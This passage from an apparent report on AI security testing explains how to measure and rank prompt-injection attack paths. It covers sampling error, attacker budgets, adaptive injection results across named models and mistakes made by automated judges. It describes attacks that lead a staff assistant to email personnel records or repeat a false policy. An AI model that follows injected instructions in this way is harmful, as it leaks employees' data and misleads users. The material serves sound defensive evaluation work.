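NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, gives more detail about the draft that OWASP released for comment in July. The final version has the same eight phases, though some details may have changed. Under the draft, testers should measure how much data an attack exposed and how far the damage could spread, rate severity on a consistent scale, and write a report that executives, engineers and compliance staff can understand.

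The draft's measures include attack success rate, false-positive rate and pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Pass@k matters when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 65%. Reporting only the 10% figure could make the path seem less urgent than it is.

According to the draft, the team should pair every confirmed exploit with a way to detect it, such as a monitoring rule, as part of repair. In path A, the rule could raise an alert when the assistant opens a personnel record after reading a supplier's proposal. This alert would not change the path's score under the healthcare paper's method, so the owner should list it separately in the report.

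Successful attacks also become regression tests, which developers run automatically whenever they change the system. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a separate guide, adds that after the repair, the owner should calculate the remaining risk and retest the system.

In the worked example, the owner would need to retest the permission check with at least two employee accounts. An account with no right to personnel records would show whether the check blocks path B and the usual form of path A. A human-resources manager's account would show what path A can still do when the employee asking about suppliers is allowed to open the records. The owner could then replace the invented 80% and 90% in the calculation with the test results and check whether the finance-system fix should still come next.

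## How far can a risk ranking be trusted?

Test results are better than invented probabilities, but they also contain errors. Suppose path A succeeds in four of five runs on a test copy of the staff assistant, and path C succeeds in two of five. Path A's observed success rate is twice path C's, but a gap of two or more successes would appear in about a third of such tests even if both paths had a true success rate of 60%.

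### Too few runs

A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved a measured rate. The Wilson interval works well for small tests. If a path succeeds in a share *p* of *n* runs, the limits of the interval are

[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If testers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. A simpler textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), would give path A a range of 45% to 115%, which is impossible. Wilson limits always stay between 0% and 100%.

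| Runs per path | Interval if 80% succeed | Interval if 40% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% to 96% | 12% to 77% |
| 25 | 61% to 91% | 23% to 59% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 31% to 50% |

With five runs, the intervals overlap widely, so the two paths could easily swap ranks in a second test. With 25 runs, the intervals no longer overlap. Detecting smaller differences takes far more runs. A tester needs about 97 runs per path for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 60% and 40%, and nearly 390 per path for a difference between 50% and 40%.

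These figures assume that the runs are independent. Running one hostile proposal 100 times gives a precise success rate for that proposal, but doesn't show much about how other texts an attacker might write would perform. In NVIDIA's test of AI-Q, each snapshot had 105 runs but only 21 different attacks. If the result depends mainly on the attack's wording, the evidence is closer to that from 21 independent tests than from 105.

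### How hard the attacker tries

More runs don't make a ranking reliable if the tester gives one path more attempts than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which a jailbreak method called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and another, called GCG, on 31%. Generation Exploitation could use the best of 392 responses to each request, while GCG got only one response. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

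Chouldechova and colleagues then gave a small Llama 2 model the plain requests from another jailbreak study, without any jailbreak. They sampled 50 responses to each request, at a setting that makes the output very random, and got a success rate of 83%. The best jailbreak in the other study had reached 88% with about 50 attempts, though the two tests used different judges.

The number of attempts an attacker gets can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one path always works in 20% of test cases and never in the rest, while another has a 10% chance of working in every case. With one attempt per case, the first path succeeds in 20% of cases and the second in 10%. With ten independent attempts per case, the first still succeeds in 20%, but the second succeeds in about 65%. The average success rate from single attempts therefore isn't enough to predict what a persistent attacker could do.

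An attacker who also learns from each failure can do much more. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected prompt injections from real websites and tried them against seven models that browse the web for a user. On each of 1,024 tasks, the attacker started with the original injection and revised it after each failure, for up to 64 attempts. A fixed verifier decided whether the attack had worked.

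| Model under attack | Original injection | After up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% |

Kimi K2 is among the three safest models in the first column but the most vulnerable in the second. Sonnet 5 moves from fourth place to safest. With this many tasks, chance is unlikely to explain the change between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, and the paper promotes a detector they built, but that interest affects the detector's results more directly than this comparison.

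Attack success also varies with the type of harm. After adaptation, Sonnet 5 gave the attacker's answer in 40.6% of the tasks where that was the goal, but changed files, messages or other stored data in only 7.9% of the tasks that required it. A single success rate for "injection" would overstate the chance of changes to stored data, which are often the more serious harm.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* shows that measured attack success depends heavily on the attacker's ability. The 87% resistance rate mentioned earlier for Gemini 4 Argon was against attacks by Argon itself. Three weaker Gemini models never succeeded against it within the same 150 queries, so a company that tested with one of them would have reported a success rate of zero. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, Argon succeeded in 65% of scenarios when it started without stored strategies, and in 95% when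 it could carry lessons from one scenario to the next.

Google DeepMind ran these tests on its own models, with the defences outside the model switched off. The attacker's goal was a random, often harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request. The rates are therefore useful for comparing attackers, but they don't show how often Google's products would cause harm.

Even with equal budgets, an attacker may be better suited to one target than another. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns against comparing models on its injection test because the attacker had trained against Claude models. The same problem could affect a ranking of paths, since an attacker trained on emails might make a path that starts in an email look riskier than one that starts in a shared file.

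Borrowed attacks can also make a path look too safe if they were developed against more vulnerable models, as in the tests on GPT-5 described earlier. In the public competition, such attacks rarely worked on more robust models, while attacks that worked on the most robust models also succeeded in 44% to 81% of attempts against others, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

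The software around the model also affects whether an attack succeeds. *INFUSE* took 456 attacks that had succeeded in one agent program and replayed them in Claude Code or Codex, with the same model and task. Only 102, or 22%, succeeded again. Some of this drop would happen in any repeat, because the researchers chose only attacks that had worked. Still, an owner who moves an assistant to new software should measure its attack paths again.

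Damianakis and Psounis recommend stating the number of attempts with every success rate, and they show how their own results vary with that number. To rank attack paths, the tester should try each path the same number of times and check whether the order changes as that number grows.

### When the judge makes mistakes

If a language model decides whether each attack worked, its errors enter the success rate. Let *a* be the true rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. As Chouldechova and colleagues show, the expected result is

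measured rate = *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*).

Suppose the judge reads only the staff assistant's final answer. It misses some of path A's leaks because the record went out in an email. It also counts some harmless answers as successes for path C because they mention the false leave policy, even though the assistant is questioning it. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Path A | Path C |
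|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 40% |
| Real successes the judge recognises | 70% | 95% |
| Failures the judge counts as successes | 5% | 30% |
| Measured success rate | 37.5% | 56% |

Path A is easier to exploit, but the judge puts path C well ahead. More runs would only make the wrong order look more certain. If people label a sample of results from each path, the tester can estimate *t* and *f* and correct the measured rate:

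*a* = (measured rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

The corrected rate for path A is (0.375 − 0.05) / 0.65 = 50%, and for path C it is (0.56 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 40%. The correction works only if the labelled sample resembles the rest of the results, and it is imprecise when the sample is small.

Rare attacks are especially hard to measure. If an attack works 1% of the time, and the judge recognises 90% of real successes but has a 5% false-positive rate, the measured success rate will be about 6%. Repeated attempts make this worse. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, an attacker who generates 100 of them has about a 63% chance of being credited with at least one false success.

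### How often do judges get it wrong?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses to harmful requests and tested four specialised judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. In one comparison, an attack called Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false positives. Best-of-N tries many variations of a request, which gives a judge many chances to mistake a harmless response for a harmful one.

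However, the sample was unusually difficult. People labelled only responses that another judge had flagged as harmful, and they agreed with that judge on 22% of them. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but its counts are clear.) The sample left out ordinary refusals, which are much easier to judge, and it cannot be used to estimate how many harmful responses that other judge missed.

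Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, reports better results from tests of six judging methods on two sets of human-labelled responses, one of 400 and one of 330. The best method, JADES, divides a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response to each. It agreed with people on 92.3% and 95.2% of responses in the two sets. The HarmBench classifier, which fell to 45% in one of the comparisons in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, reached 88.3% on Mu's first set. A judge's measured accuracy evidently depends heavily on which responses it is tested on.

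A judge can also agree with people on most attacks even when many of the successes it reports are false alarms. On Mu's second set, the JailbreakBench judge agreed with people 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the attacks it counted as successful really were. Most attacks in that set had failed, so the judge could reach high agreement by getting the failures right.

Other judges miss successful attacks. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one person labelled 618 responses, most of them cases where the automatic grader was inconsistent or undecided. The person found 494 successful attacks, while the grader found 402 and caught only 69% of those the person identified. Testers therefore can't correct every judge by subtracting a standard amount.

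A panel of judges is sometimes more accurate than a single judge. *INFUSE* compared its usual judge, GPT-4o-mini, with human labels on 219 runs, many of which the researchers chose because three judges had disagreed about them. GPT-4o-mini recognised 60% of the successful attacks, while a majority vote of the three recognised 95%. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a three-judge panel agreed with people on 89.0% of 600 responses. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges could agree almost unanimously and still be wrong, so a panel also needs to be checked against human labels.

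### Fixed verifiers can change the order

A fixed program can avoid some of these mistakes by checking what happened to the system. *LITMUS* (2026) compared both approaches with human labels on 351 agent runs. Checks of the computer's files and settings agreed with the labels at a kappa of 0.960, and a judge that assessed the conversation agreed at 0.918. Agreement was high for both, and the fixed checks had only a small advantage in this test.

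The choice made a larger difference in *INFUSE*, where the two methods reversed the order of some models.

| Model | Attack success according to the judge | According to the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% |

Each model had 1,599 runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The researchers inspected 50 cases across the benchmark in which the judge and the verifier disagreed. When only the judge reported success, the agent had usually started to follow the attacker's instructions but had not finished. Successes reported only by the verifier were often ordinary actions that happened to match the verifier's pattern.

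The method described earlier, searching outgoing emails for a dummy record, suits path A. Path C is harder to check, because a program can find the false leave figure in an answer but may not be able to tell whether the assistant endorses it. The tester may therefore need a verifier for path A and a judge for path C, and should check both against human labels before comparing the rates.

A test can also have the wrong goal, even if its judge is perfect. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one set of supposedly harmful requests included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model could answer without violating any reasonable reading of the usage policies behind the test. MIRROR's tool-choice test had a similar weakness because it counted a wrong search as a success.

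### When an error changes the first fix

An uncertain ranking can still support a clear decision. In the earlier example with invented costs, path A had a 3% chance of causing a $1 million loss in a year and ranked second, behind path C. It would rank last if its true chance were 1% and first if it were 9%.

The best first fix changes less easily. With the other figures unchanged, making the assistant search with the employee's permissions removes the most risk per dollar as long as path A's yearly chance is between 1.8% and 10.8%. The best first fix is taking bank details only from the finance system if the chance is lower, and restricting email to approved addresses if it is higher.

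An owner could repeat this calculation for each uncertain figure and spend more on testing only where a plausible error would change which fix to choose. But even a precise attack success rate doesn't give the yearly chance of an incident, which also depends on whether anyone tries the attack.

### Do risk scores predict exploitation?

For ordinary software, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is designed to estimate the chance that attackers will exploit a published vulnerability within the next 30 days. FIRST and academic researchers developed it, according to *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025). The EPSS machine-learning model uses the vulnerability's technical details, its age and reports of attacks. Unlike CVSS base scores, EPSS scores change daily.

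Researchers judge a vulnerability scoring system by its efficiency, which is the share of fixes that went to exploited vulnerabilities, and its coverage, which is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that were fixed. Suppose attackers exploit 50 of 1,000 vulnerabilities, and an owner who fixes the 100 with the highest scores fixes 30 of those 50. The efficiency is 30% (30 of 100) and the coverage is 60% (30 of 50). *Vulnerability Management Chaining* cites published research in which EPSS did significantly better than CVSS on both measures.

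The first version of EPSS, from 2021, predicted exploitation over a year. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) reports that this version had an area under the ROC curve of 0.838, which means that a randomly chosen exploited vulnerability would score higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one about 84% of the time. The same review cites research that found no clear correlation between CVSS severity and EPSS probability, which is understandable because a severe flaw may attract few attackers.

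*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) is more critical. It examined 1,226 vulnerabilities from a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Fewer than 20% had an EPSS score above 0.5 at any time before the catalogue listed them, and 22.4% had no earlier score.

The 0.5 threshold is high, because attackers exploit only a small share of published vulnerabilities. A vulnerability with a score of 0.2 could still rank near the top. The missing scores are a more serious problem, because a ranking can't be used for early warning about a vulnerability that has no score.

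The study also found that 12 of 13 exploited vulnerabilities had CVSS scores above 7.0. This is weak evidence that CVSS predicts exploitation, because many vulnerabilities that nobody exploits also have high scores. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* reports that, in a set of 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities, only five appeared in the top 100 of all four scoring systems compared. Four unrelated lists would have about half a vulnerability in common on average, so the systems agreed more than chance would predict, but their top 100 lists were still very different.

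EPSS scores only vulnerabilities listed in a public catalogue, so the owner of a private assistant can't look up its attack paths there. A missing permission check in a company's own code, for example, isn't listed.

### The missing test for language-model systems

No published study appears to have tested whether attackers later exploit the highest-ranked paths through language-model systems. The closest evidence, *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026), covers broad categories of risk. It compares the expert ranking behind OWASP's list with OWASP's incident data, after correcting the counts for errors in automatic labelling. Agreement was weak (kappa of about 0.20, with a 90% interval that included zero). Lambros and Wilson, who both help lead the OWASP project, still describe the expert ranking as robust. The comparison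 used past incidents, so it doesn't test whether the ranking predicts future ones.

A proper test would fix the rankings before the attacks begin. Researchers could list the attack paths in a varied set of RAG applications, score each path, and deposit the scores with a third party. Independent attackers who had not seen the scores would then spend equal effort on each path, and verifiers would record which attacks worked. A second team could choose its own targets to show which paths attackers try first. The Swedish exercise that tested MulVAL had a similar design, but it predicted only whether an attack was possible.

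The researchers should compare the path ranking with simpler ones, such as ranking by the highest CVSS score on each path, by number of steps or at random. If a complicated score does no better than counting steps, owners have little reason to use it. If attackers broke 60% of the high-ranked paths and 40% of the low-ranked ones, the test would need about 97 paths in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Paths in the same application often share weaknesses, so the number needed would be higher.

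A red-teaming exercise could show which paths are easiest to exploit, but not how often criminals would attempt them or how much money the victims would lose. Only later incidents can show that, and they are rare. If 100 companies each had a path with a 3% yearly chance of causing harm, there would be about three incidents a year among them on average.

Companies would also tend to close the highest-ranked paths first, which would prevent incidents there and make an accurate ranking look wrong. The researchers would therefore need to record when each company closed each path, and compare incident rates only for the time the paths were open.
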